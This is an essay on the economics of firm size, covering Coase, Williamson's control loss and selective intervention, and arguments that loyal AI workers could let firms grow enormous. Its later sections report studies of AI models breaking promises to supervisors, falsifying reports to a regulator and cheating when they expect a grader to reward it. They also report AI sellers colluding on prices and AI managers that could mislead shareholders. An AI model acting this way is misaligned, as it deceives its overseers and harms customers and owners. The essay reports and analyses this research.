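# Limits to firm size, selective intervention and whether AI removes them

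## Why firms stop growing, according to Coase and Williamson

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that studies why companies exist and how much each does for itself. A carmaker can press its own door panels or buy them from a supplier, and economists call the line between what a firm does and what it buys the firm boundary. They have long puzzled over what limits a firm's growth, since a larger firm can share equipment and overheads that smaller ones must each pay for, and can charge more once it faces fewer rivals. Most later work starts from the answers given by Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson, both Nobel laureates in economics. Coase argued that management runs into diminishing returns, and Williamson argued that the head of a large firm cannot credibly promise to leave its parts alone. Both had human managers and employees in mind, so AI systems that can do some of their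 work have reopened the question.

### Coase's stopping rule

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) began by observing that a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it, not because of prices. He asked why managers are needed at all if prices can direct production, and answered that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate a contract for each exchange, and cannot foresee exactly what to ask of the seller over a long period. Economists now call these expenses transaction costs. An employer avoids many of them by replacing a series of contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to follow orders within limits.

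Coase then asked the opposite question: "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He gave three possible reasons why costs inside the firm rise as it grows. Each further transaction may be harder to organise than the last. The person in charge may make more mistakes and fail to put people and materials to their most valuable use. The firm may also have to pay more for its inputs, since some people prefer small firms; Coase cited the argument that men would rather head a small business of their own than a department in a large one. He described the first two reasons with a phrase economists already used, "diminishing returns to management". He found it hard to say whether these or the higher input prices mattered more.

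A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it. This explains why there is more than one firm only if organising costs rise as a firm grows. If some transactions were simply always cheaper on the market, markets would survive, but one firm could still organise everything else, as Coase pointed out. He expected the cost of organising to rise with distance, with the variety of the work and with the likelihood of price changes, and a growing firm usually takes on more places and more kinds of work.

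Coase also argued that the telephone and the telegraph tend to make firms larger, because they cut the cost of organising at a distance, and that any improvement in managerial technique does the same. He qualified this in a footnote, noting that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using the market, so their effect on firm size depends on which changes more. Suppose a task costs $10 to organise inside a firm and $11 to arrange outside it. If an invention lowers these costs to $8 and $6, the task moves out of the firm, even though the firm can now organise it for less.

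The rule is hard to apply without knowing how fast inside costs rise, or why. Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, says that Coase gave very little guidance on evaluating costs and benefits at the margin, and that later economists have spent much of their effort filling the gap.

### Control loss

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, proposed a mechanism based on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain, each person working only from the previous version. In one chain of eighteen people, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat. Williamson thought company hierarchies worked the same way. One manager can direct only a limited number of people, so a growing firm has to add layers, and each layer distorts some of the reports going up and some of the orders going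 down. He called this control loss, and noted that it occurs even when subordinates share their superiors' aims, in a passage reprinted in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015).

The losses multiply. If 90% of the top manager's instructions reach the next layer intact, and 95% of those reach the workers, then 85.5% of the original arrives. In the formal model each manager directs *s* people, a share *a* of a superior's intentions survives each step down, and the firm has *n* levels, counting the workers as one. The number of workers is then s^(n−1), while output is only (as)^(n−1). Write P for the price of output, r for the non-wage cost of a unit, w for a worker's wage and b for the ratio of pay at one level to pay at the level below. Profit comes to

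P(as)^(n−1) − w·s^n/(s − b) − r(as)^(n−1).

In a simplified case of the formula, each manager directs 10 people, and a worker costs 1 and yields 1.5 if orders arrive intact. Supervisors' pay and all other costs are ignored. With *k* layers of management, the firm has 10^k workers and earns 10^k × (1.5a^k − 1).

| Layers of management | Workers | Profit if 90% survives each layer | Profit if 95% survives | Profit if 99% survives |
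|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 21.5 | 35 | 47 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 93.5 | 286 | 455 |
| 4 | 10,000 | −159 | 2,218 | 4,409 |
| 7 | 10 million | −2.8 million | 475,000 | 4.0 million |
| 8 | 100 million | −35 million | −487,000 | 38 million |

At 90% accuracy at each layer, the most profitable firm has three layers and 1,000 workers. A fourth layer would cut each worker's yield to 0.98, less than the worker costs. At 95%, the most profitable firm has seven layers and ten million workers. At 99%, profit keeps growing up to the fortieth layer, when the firm would need far more workers than there are people, so in practice there is no limit. Halving the error at each layer roughly doubles the number of layers a firm can profitably have. Since each layer multiplies the workforce by ten, modest gains in accuracy make the most profitable firm enormously larger. Counting supervisors' pay would lower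 every profit figure in the table without changing this pattern.

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz challenged the model in 1978. They argued that the limit depends on how supervision works, and that it vanishes if employees cannot tell when someone is checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that their argument holds only under strong extra assumptions, and cite a later mathematical refutation. Williamson himself raised a more serious objection to the model.

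### The selective intervention puzzle

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, conceded that his earlier model treats the whole firm as if it were run from the top, with all information travelling up and all orders travelling down. Firms don't have to work that way. Suppose one company buys another and tells both sets of managers to carry on as before. The merged firm should do as well as the two did apart. Headquarters then overrules the managers only when joint action would bring a net gain, such as from placing a bulk order or ending haggling over a delivery. The merged firm now does better than the two did apart. It can buy a third company on the same terms, and a fourth, and nothing in the argument stops the process before one firm owns everything.

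Williamson called this policy selective intervention. Control loss does not prevent it, because decisions that would suffer from being passed up to the top are made lower down. The limited capacity of any one mind, which the economist Frank Knight blamed in 1921 for limiting firm size, does not prevent it either. A merger adds no uncertainty to what the two firms already faced, and it can leave each decision with the person who made it before. Yet economies contain many firms, so some step in the argument must be wrong.

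In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares a dozen separate firms with one large firm that has a dozen divisions. Each separate firm has its own chief executive, board and investors, publishes accounts, and ties its chief executive's pay to results. In the large firm, the people who would have been chief executives manage divisions instead. The firm collects the same accounts for each division as far as it can, offers the managers the same incentives, and issues tracking stocks so that investors can bet on a single division. Its chief executive looks for rare chances to coordinate and otherwise leaves the divisions alone. The puzzle is why the dozen separate firms should do any better.

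Hanson sorts the possible answers into "can't", where Williamson's belongs, and "won't". Perhaps divisions cannot reproduce the accounts, investor scrutiny or incentives of independent firms. Or perhaps they could, but few chief executives would choose this arrangement, because a head office that seldom acts is hard to reconcile with the highest pay and status in the company. Hanson finds "won't" more plausible but admits that the obstacles do not sound insurmountable, and an owner who found a way to restrain head office would have a large advantage over those who had not.

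Williamson considered a firm that buys a supplier whose owner had also managed it. The former owner stays on to run the supply division and, under the terms of the merger, keeps whatever the division earns after costs. Williamson called rewards that let people keep most of the gain from their own effort high-powered incentives. The division carries on as before, except that it must give way when the buyer wants a change. But the manager no longer owns the machines, and so has reason to run them hard and leave the maintenance to a successor. Headquarters can also shrink the division's earnings without formally breaking its word, because it sets the price at which the division sells to the rest of the firm and decides which costs to charge to it. The manager cannot respond by taking the machines and leaving, as an independent supplier could, because the firm now owns them.

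Suppose a division manager could save $1 million, but would need $0.6 million to make up for the effort and worry. An independent owner in the same position would go ahead and be $0.4 million better off. Headquarters promises the manager the same reward, but once the saving has come in, it can use its control of the accounts to claim half. The manager expects this and does nothing, because the remaining $0.5 million would not make up for the effort and worry, so they lose the $0.4 million gain they could have shared. Headquarters would gladly bind itself beforehand to take only $0.3 million, which would leave both sides better off, but the manager knows that it would profit by taking more once the work is done. Headquarters lacks a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the person who made it cannot gain by breaking it. An employee who wanted no reward for the effort,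 as some people expect of AI workers, would make the saving anyway.

Williamson retells a case from the economist Branko Horvat that follows this pattern. A computer centre in a socialist enterprise could not cover its costs, and the enterprise's council agreed that the staff should share in any improvement. A capable new manager then produced a large surplus. The council said the scheme did not apply and divided the money as it saw fit, arguing that these workers could not be allowed to earn more than others. After that, the centre went back to making losses.

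A parent firm may break its promises to a business it has acquired for reasons other than greed. In 1980 Tenneco, an American conglomerate with nearly 100,000 employees, bought Houston Oil and Minerals, which had 1,200. Tenneco agreed to run Houston as an independent subsidiary and offered Houston's oil explorers special pay, but its own managers then insisted on the same pay standard for everyone. By October 1981 Houston had lost 34% of its management and 25% of its exploration staff, many of them to independent producers that offered a share in whatever oil they found. Williamson called such cases only suggestive.

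Firms usually respond by replacing high-powered incentives with salaries for division managers and checks on their work. This protects the machines and makes it easier to change plans, but weakens the drive to save and to innovate. The trade-off is worthwhile where a supplier's equipment suits only one buyer and constant renegotiation between independent companies would be ruinous. Where many suppliers could do the job, Williamson expected firms to buy from the market.

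Williamson's argument is weaker for companies that salaried managers already run, which includes most large ones. When two such companies merge, no owner-manager loses an incentive, and he acknowledged that the puzzle of why firms stop growing then remains almost entirely unsolved. He pointed to subtler losses that arise as promotion comes to depend more on getting along with the rest of the firm, internal suppliers get second chances that outside suppliers would not, and divisions trade favours. He described some of these losses as speculative and the study of bureaucratic failure as underdeveloped.

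Economists often call selective intervention "impossible", which is also too strong. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, reads Williamson as saying only that a merger damages incentives, and that this harm must be weighed against the harm from broken promises between separate companies. Foss adds that courts enforce market contracts imperfectly too. Where courts are very weak, promises might be kept better within a firm than in a market.

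### Owners who stay in the game

Economists have since built formal models of why the merged firm cannot copy the separate ones, and Crémer finds a common thread in them. In older contract theory, the principal (the party who hires) offers a contract, and only the agent acts after that. In every solution to the puzzle, the owner "stays in the game" after both have signed. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published the first formal answer in 1986. In their model, ownership decides who controls the machines if later bargaining breaks down, which changes how much effort each side puts in beforehand. In Michael Riordan's 1990 model, the owner controls the accounts and manipulates them to avoid paying a promised reward, much as in the $1 million example. Other economists have studied informal understandings that the two sides renew each period, where the manager's actions depend on what the owner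 will want to do in the future.

A kinder, better-informed owner would not solve the problem either, according to a model Crémer published in 1995. In the model, a manager's ability and effort both raise the chance of a good result. A distant customer sees only the result and may drop a supplier after a bad one. An owner with inside information can see that an able manager was merely unlucky, and keeps them on. This decision is sensible and harms nobody at the time, but the owner cannot commit to ignoring what they know, so managers who foresee the decision have less reason to work hard.

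The same weakness lies behind what Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call influence costs: the effort people spend on swaying their superiors' decisions and the bad decisions that result, including those that come from attempts to limit lobbying. One example is the month a division head spends preparing the case for a bigger budget. Bosses struggle to discourage lobbying by ignoring it, because the people who lobby often have information the boss needs, and once the boss has heard it, acting on it is the right thing to do. Everyone in the firm can foresee this, so the lobbying continues.

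Crémer points out the reverse puzzle. If two companies would gain from a merger, they could instead sign a contract to behave exactly as if they had merged, and no merger would ever be worthwhile. The contract fails for the same reason as the promise of restraint, because the parties remain free to act afterwards and separate owners will not want the same things as a single owner would.

### Evidence from human firms

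Something does seem to limit how large firms grow. Canbäck's survey of earlier studies in *Limits of Firm Size* (1997) cites an estimate that overall industrial concentration in the United States rose only from 35% to 37% between 1947 and 1982. Figures like these are consistent with a limit to firm size but give little evidence of its cause, and antitrust laws may have played a part.

Staffan Canbäck's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002) tested Williamson's explanation directly, using the 784 manufacturing firms that were the largest in the United States in 1998. Canbäck looked for four kinds of bureaucratic failure that Williamson had described: distorted communication, senior managers out of touch with staff and shareholders, alienated employees, and weak incentives. He used structural equation models, which estimate several linked relationships at once, and the results supported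 all five of his hypotheses. Bureaucratic failure increased with size and was associated with slower growth and lower profits. Economies of scale had the opposite effect on performance, and the form of a firm's organisation and the specialisation of its assets reduced the harm from bureaucratic failure. Because these influences largely cancel out, a simple comparison of size with performance shows no strong link.

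This is useful support for the claim that size has bureaucratic costs. But it depends heavily on how well Canbäck measured things as elusive as alienation, and a cross-section of firms cannot establish causation. It also doesn't resolve the puzzle, because the correlations would be much the same whether the headquarters of large firms were unable to hold back from intervening or unwilling to.

The result of a more recent study at first seems to go against Williamson. *Functional Strategy Implementation in Multi-Unit Organizations* (2025), by Michael Glock, Nicolai Foss, Phillip Nell and Torben Pedersen, examines what happens when headquarters overrules decisions that it had delegated. They studied 528 subunits of one European financial services company, spread over 13 countries and 48 functions such as IT and human resources. Foss describes the design in *More on Selective Intervention*,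 on his site Notes from a Strategy Scholar. The researchers surveyed several people at two points in time about how often headquarters intervened and how well the subunits carried out strategy. Subunits implemented strategy better where staff across a function saw intervention as frequent. The researchers suggest that people read regular intervention as guidance, whereas rare intervention leaves them unsure what it means.

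The result counts against the idea that intervention always demoralises. But it comes from one company, and headquarters did not vary its habits at random. The study measured how well subunits carried out strategy, not how profitable they were, and did not compare them with independent firms. Internal IT and human-resources units also don't usually keep their own profits. Williamson's argument concerns people who stand to lose the gains from their effort. Where a firm has already replaced those gains with salaries, intervention by headquarters can do less damage to incentives.

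## The view that AI removes the limits to firm size

Several writers expect AI to supply workers, including managers, who want nothing for themselves, and expect firms to grow far larger as a result. Their argument concerns Williamson's puzzle, because intervention by headquarters would then do little harm to incentives. Others argue that AI systems can share knowledge and process information on a scale no human management can match. This argument concerns control loss and Coase's diminishing returns to management.

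### Workers with no aims of their own

The argument from loyalty began with a thought experiment about copied human minds. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. An employer could test one such emulation in staged situations, inspect its software, save it once its loyalties were clear, and run as many copies as the work required. The copies would start with the same motives, but different experiences might later change them. Each copy would therefore agree to be deleted after working briefly and be replaced by a new copy of the saved version. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

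Shulman also expected such groups to be more productive. An employer could save a worker at its most alert and use that version for every task that takes less than an hour, which might multiply output on those tasks several times. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best. Shulman was writing about competition between emulations and did not discuss limits to firm size, but his superorganism would not have the conflict between owner and manager on which Williamson's argument depends.

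The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to organisations in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that bureaucracy and conflicting interests cancel out the economies of scale in human organisations, and that an AI could avoid much of this because its parts need not have preferences of their own. It would also keep secrets better, because it would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a 2019 post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, centres the argument on the size of companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

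Dai imagines a company in which every worker is an AI that is intent-aligned to the chief executive, meaning it tries to do what the chief executive wants. Dai thinks companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and that most of this cost comes from differences in what people want. A company of loyal AIs would need little auditing or supervision and would avoid the principal-agent problem, the losses that arise when someone acting for another has different aims and private information. Considering output alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy.

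Such a company could gain a lot by growing. One of Dai's examples is a merger between monopolies in different industries, which can then supply each other at cost. Suppose a part costs $2 to make, the finished product has no other costs, nobody will pay more than $10 for it, and each $1 cut in its price adds 1,000 buyers. If the only parts maker and the only manufacturer each set their most profitable price, the part sells for $6 and the product for $8, and together they earn $12,000. A merged firm would charge $6 for the product and earn $16,000, so the owners and the customers would be better off.

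Honesty matters as much as effort in Dai's argument. A seller cannot learn what a product is worth to buyers by asking them, because they would all name a low figure. In the comments, Dai argued that copies of a single AI would have the same values, or nearly so, and could simply ask each other for the information they needed. If that is right, it would also end the lobbying that Milgrom and Roberts described. An AI running a division would be as willing to report that its budget was too large as that it was too small, and headquarters could act on the report without encouraging exaggeration in future.

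Williamson's puzzle then no longer arises. An AI manager with no personal stake makes the $1 million saving from the earlier example even if headquarters takes all of it. It has no reason to run the machines hard to improve this year's figures, because it gains nothing from them. Headquarters has to promise restraint only because human managers care what they will be paid, and an AI manager's effort doesn't depend on that promise. The firm can buy a third company and a fourth on the same terms without weakening the incentives in either.

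However, loyal managers do not restrain the person they are loyal to. A human chief executive with a staff of obedient AIs would still need to justify a high salary, which Hanson described on Overcoming Bias as the motive for meddling, and would meet less resistance. The meddling would still do harm, though less than in a human firm, because bad orders would not discourage the managers who received them.

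Dai expected AI firms to outgrow even Shulman's superorganisms. A group of emulations must either copy one trusted person for every job or copy the best person for each job, and in the second case the workers no longer share the same values. Copies of an AI could each specialise and probably keep the same aims. The whole argument depends on their aims staying the same, because a firm whose AI workers had even slightly different aims would face some of the old costs again.

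### Loyal workers and complicated plans

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling but doubted that differences in values were the main problem. When he worked at large companies, he did not disagree with the company's plan, but the plan, so far as there was one, was too large and complex for him to understand easily. Explaining it in full to every worker might take a great deal of work even if all of them were loyal, and different parts of the firm would still be good at different things. This is close to Williamson's point that control loss occurs even when subordinates share their superiors' aims.

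Dai replied that a firm with fully loyal managers would not need to explain the whole plan. It could adopt Hanson's arrangement, in which divisions run themselves and the chief executive rarely steps in, for instance to get them to charge each other efficient prices. The divisions would need to know no more than independent firms do now. On this view, loyalty lets a firm operate with as little communication as a market does, though it does not make communication any easier.

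Shah then raised another disadvantage of a single large firm, which is that its divisions survive or fail together, whereas the successes and failures of competing companies show who does a job well. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts, and headquarters could close one whose losses outweighed its value to the rest of the firm. That works less well if each division is the only producer of its kind, as Shah had been assuming, because no other producer could replace it. Shah guessed that the harm from losing competition was small, and came to think that conflicts between principals and agents matter considerably more than other coordination problems.

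Dai was less sure by the end. Hanson had said that people with perfectly matching values can still coordinate quite badly, and Dai could not find out which other obstacles Hanson had in mind. The size of the effect depends heavily on how much of a large firm's inefficiency comes from conflicting aims and how much from complexity, and neither Dai nor Shah had data on this.

### Copies that share what they know

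*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) addresses the problem of complexity. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines Google run by copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai cannot oversee 200,000 employees and has to rely on filtered reports. Copies of the AI could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's software and conduct every negotiation. The number of copies would depend only on how many chips Google gave them.

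The copies would report to a central AI that Patel calls "mega-Sundar". It would learn from everything they saw, through written summaries, internal representations shared between their neural networks, or direct updates to its parameters. It would then send out new specialised copies that already had this knowledge. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this role, since a single good strategic decision could be worth billions.

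Each step addresses a particular limit. If messages between copies arrive almost intact, adding layers of management barely distorts orders and reports, and the firm in Williamson's model can keep growing well past the sizes at which human firms become unprofitable. A central mind that grows with its supply of chips is also not bound by Knight's limit on what one manager can take in. Patel concludes, as Coase's rule suggests, that firms will probably become much larger if organising work inside them becomes so cheap. Coase's caution applies here, because AI may also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders. Patel gives only a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and he does not think that a single giant firm is inevitable.

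Copying could also give large firms a cost advantage that does not depend on management. A developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. The research organisation Epoch AI models output as proportional to I × T^c, where T is the computing power spent on training, I is the computing power spent on running copies, and c measures how readily one can replace the other. Epoch earlier estimated c at around 1, with much uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both T and I quadruples output, because the firm has twice as many copies and each is twice as efficient. The relationship holds only over a limited range, and the calculation leaves out any fall in prices as output rises. The argument also applies better to large AI developers than to large carmakers or retailers, which can rent a model that someone else has trained.

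Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the obstacles to unlimited firm growth seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI. People pass on information slowly and know more than they can put into words, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. Most people also dislike work, so firms have to watch them or pay them for results. Designers could in principle give AI agents goals that leave no reason to shirk. Hadfield and Koh say the consequences for industry depend on whether AI agents turn out to coordinate better than people.

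Proponents of this view distinguish growth within an industry from growth across industries. Within an industry, AI agents produce training data as they work, and a firm can copy any improvement to all of them, so its costs may keep falling as it expands. Across industries, skills learned in one line of business may carry over to another, and AI may make it cheaper to keep very different activities in one firm.

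For growth across industries, they draw on a model that Chen, Elliott and Koh developed in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (2023) to explain the rise of internet conglomerates. Firms in the model own scarce capabilities, such as a technology or a body of customer data, which make them competitive in the markets where those capabilities are useful. They can merge and pool their capabilities, split and divide them, or acquire ones that nobody owns yet. Chen and colleagues looked for industry structures in which no such move would be profitable, and calculated upper and lower bounds on the size of the largest firm. As more of the same capabilities become useful across markets, both bounds jump.

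A firm whose capabilities are rarely useful outside its home market soon stops expanding. But once each new market typically opens the way to more than one other, expansion can sustain itself, which is roughly why the change might be sudden. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI could push the economy past this point, from many specialised firms to a few that operate across a vast range of industries. They add that large firms need not have market power. The model shows that such a jump is possible, but not how near it is. Economists who favour this approach conceded in a column for CEPR, a network of economic researchers, that they did not yet know how to identify firms' capabilities or measure how those capabilities fit together.

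### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

The most detailed formal argument is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). The title refers to a 1945 essay in which Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that its holder cannot easily put it into words or hand it over. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply Hayek's point to firms, building on Grossman and Hart's model of ownership and bargaining.

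The model starts with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each party can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds according to what each would add, averaged over every order in which the three could join the venture. The managers cannot team up without headquarters. A manager's reward for a little extra effort is therefore the sum of three parts:

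- a third of what the effort adds when all three work together;
- a sixth of what it adds when the manager works with headquarters alone;
- half of what it adds when the manager works alone.

If headquarters owns the cafés, a manager working alone has no café, so the last part is zero. But headquarters can coordinate the two cafés, which multiplies the middle part by λ, the coordination gain. If the managers own the cafés, λ doesn't apply to the middle part, but each manager still has a café to run without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use α, which ranges from 0 to 1, for the share of the effort's value that a manager who owns a café can realise without headquarters. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold central ownership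 is sure to produce more.

Hayek's objection applies when only the local manager has the knowledge that makes a café worth running. Headquarters can still own both cafés, but when it works with only one manager it cannot use the other café, so the middle part of the reward no longer includes the coordination gain. Separate ownership is always better in this version, because common ownership takes away the managers' fallback without giving them anything in return or giving headquarters more reason to invest.

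AI changes the result by making the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that extract working habits from recordings and transcripts of skilled employees, and to sales data from which a distant office can learn more about local tastes than a shopkeeper knows. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the first result holds again and a large enough λ favours central ownership. They note that headquarters' own expertise could also become easy to copy. Local owners might then be able to manage without headquarters, though strong links between the units would still favour central ownership.

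The remaining obstacle is attention. Suppose there are N local units and headquarters can process only K of them, so that it obtains the coordination gain on those alone. If the units are alike, central ownership is sure to win when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The table gives the threshold for a firm with ten units.

| Units headquarters can process (K) | Threshold for λ if α = 0.1 | If α = 0.5 | If α = 0.9 |
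|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

With α at 0.5, a headquarters that can process two units has to make effort about eight times as valuable before central ownership is certain to be better, while one that can process all ten has to make it only about 60% more valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect K to rise because models can read hundreds or thousands of pages at once, look up relevant records in very large databases, and produce answers faster and more cheaply.

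The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can be better even below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' own investments are especially valuable, so a falling threshold does not show that firms used to be too small to benefit from central ownership. The model also contains no estimate of λ, so it does not show whether any real industry is close to the threshold.

It also makes limited attention more harmful than it need be. When headquarters owns a unit it cannot process, the manager's effort adds nothing to the part of the reward that depends on working with headquarters alone. A firm that practised selective intervention would let such a unit carry on as before. If the unit kept its ordinary value there, the same algebra would give a threshold of 1 + (N/K) × α(N + 1)/(N − 1). With α at 0.5, that is about 4.1 when headquarters can process two units, which is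 half the original figure, and still 1.6 when it can process all ten. Extra capacity would still favour central ownership, but by less.

The managers in this model still care about their own rewards, as Williamson's do. AI transfers their knowledge and lets headquarters attend to more, but it does not make anyone more loyal. Separate ownership still strengthens managers' incentives by giving them a fallback. The case for larger firms can therefore hold even with self-interested workers, if coordination is valuable enough to make up for the weaker incentives under central ownership.

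### A headquarters that can bind itself

AI might even restore those incentives by making headquarters' promises believable. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents may be able to read each other's source code before they act, which would let them make commitments that people cannot. They cite work by Moshe Tennenholtz on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and betrays it otherwise. Both then cooperate, even if they play only once, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

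This extends easily to the selective intervention puzzle, though Hadfield and Koh do not apply it there. A firm could let an AI make decisions about its divisions under a rule that the managers can inspect. The rule might allow headquarters to overrule a division only when the expected gain exceeds a stated sum, and to take no more than $0.3 million of any $1 million saving. After reading the rule, the manager in the earlier example could count on $0.7 million, more than the $0.6 million needed, and would make the saving.

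An AI might also commit itself to staying ignorant, which the well-informed owner in Crémer's model could not do. Hadfield and Koh mention that AI agents might choose not to record new information, and Shulman proposed returning monitors to an earlier saved state so that they could not misuse what they had seen. An AI headquarters could likewise check a division for fraud and keep no information that would make it more lenient with the manager later.

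One objection is that the owner can rewrite the rule. Tennenholtz's programs work because neither player can change them once the game begins, whereas the owner of a firm can replace its software after the saving is made. Reading the code tells a manager what the AI will do while it runs, but that doesn't help if the owner has a reason to switch it off. The owner could also leave the code alone and use accounting to reduce a division's reported profits.

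Shulman addressed a similar problem between distrustful states by proposing that both sides staff the monitoring team, inside a system that neither could tamper with. A firm could copy this by giving managers or an outside trustee a veto over changes to the rule and to the accounts. The promise would then be credible, but headquarters would need the veto holder's consent to step in when something happened that the rule did not cover. It would have to bargain with its own division much as it would with an independent supplier.

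## The view that the limits remain when AI does the work

The case for much larger firms assumes that AI workers share the firm's goals and can pool their knowledge. Some writers who make this case also give reasons to doubt it. They and others point out that even a fully automated firm has to deal with people, including its shareholders, its customers and the founders of companies it buys.

### Workers who aim at the measure

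Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI with writing a contract. A contract cannot cover every situation, and neither can the reward that a developer uses to train a model. The trained model pursues some goal effectively, but the developer cannot be sure what that goal is. This uncertainty weakens Hadfield and Koh's own suggestion that designers could remove any reason for an AI to shirk.

Developers often train models by having an automated grader score their work and reinforcing whatever scores well. A model may then learn to please the grader rather than to do what its developer intended, and nobody can tell which it has learned as long as both lead to the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles,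 memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while the company's leaders demand honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could not complete the task without that tool.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator, the late version's behavior also depended far more on these beliefs than the early version's did.

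Human managers game internal measures in a similar way. In Williamson's example, a division manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit can raise it by skipping maintenance. The manager does this for money, while the model games its measures because training favoured the habit, but in both cases good figures no longer prove good work. The AI case is easier in one respect. The late version usually kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so a firm that could measure exactly what it wanted might get it. Reward-seeking models therefore need the auditing that Wei Dai expected loyal AI workers to make unnecessary, but they do not bring back all of Williamson's problem, because they still have no bonus to lose.

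The best reply is that firms will not employ models without safety training. They could also test one AI worker thoroughly before copying it, as Shulman proposed. But a reward-seeking model has a strong reason to behave well in a test, and Højmark and colleagues saw models choose the users' preference because they guessed the evaluators wanted this. Finished models can have this problem too. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, in which the testing organisation METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

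### Shareholders who know little

Patel concedes in *What fully automated firms will look like* that the principal-agent problem gets worse at the top. The AI managers would know everything that happens in the firm, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. If the managers had learned to pursue whatever measure their overseers used, they would try to raise reported profit or the share price, and they could influence both through the reports they write.

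Shareholders could respond by hiring AI auditors. An auditor that read every message between the managers might learn more than any human board does today, because human executives settle a great deal in conversation. Auditing would work less well if the managers exchanged internal representations instead of text, as Patel imagines, because people cannot read these directly. Auditors that run on the same model as the managers may also miss what the managers miss.

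Shareholders find it harder to judge managers as firms grow. They can judge a carmaker's managers by comparing its results with those of other carmakers, but each merger leaves fewer carmakers to compare. This does not necessarily keep firms small, because managers who escape scrutiny may expand a firm well past the point where expansion is profitable. The weaker oversight is therefore better evidence that giant AI firms would serve their owners badly than that they would not exist.

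### Growth without outside prices

A firm also needs a way to tell whether its plans are good. Patel takes up the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that internal planning can be more efficient than a market in the short run, but that it needs a slower, unbiased check from outside. Profits and losses provide that check. A firm that grows too large may keep improving by its own measures while drifting from what customers want.

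Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, prefers a related explanation of the limits to firm size, from the economist Ludwig von Mises. Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owns all the machines and materials, nobody trades them, so they have no prices and the planner cannot tell which use of them is worth most. A firm that owned every maker and every user of some component would have the same problem with that component.

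Suppose a firm makes a valve that adds $4 to the value of its pumps, while independent boiler makers would pay $5 for it. The firm can see from their offers that it should sell the valves. If it buys all the boiler makers, the offers stop. The firm might then charge its pump division $3.50 for each valve and record a profit on every pump, although each valve would have been worth $1 more in a boiler.

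Loyal AI managers could solve this version of the problem, because the boiler division would report that a valve is worth $5 to it. But that figure is an estimate. An independent boiler maker that overestimates the value of valves loses money and eventually closes, whereas copies of one AI might all make the same error with nobody outside to correct them.

A firm could recreate the test by letting its divisions compete and giving more resources to those that do well, as Patel suggests. But the divisions might coordinate rather than compete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight AI sellers each tried to maximise their own profit. The sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they had no direct communication, they still used the public listings to match each other's prices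 to the penny.

The argument from missing prices also applies only in extreme cases. A firm that still buys some of its valves from independent makers can see what they cost, and its final customers can always refuse to buy. Even if Mises was right, firms could grow far beyond their present size before they lost these checks.

### Promises to people

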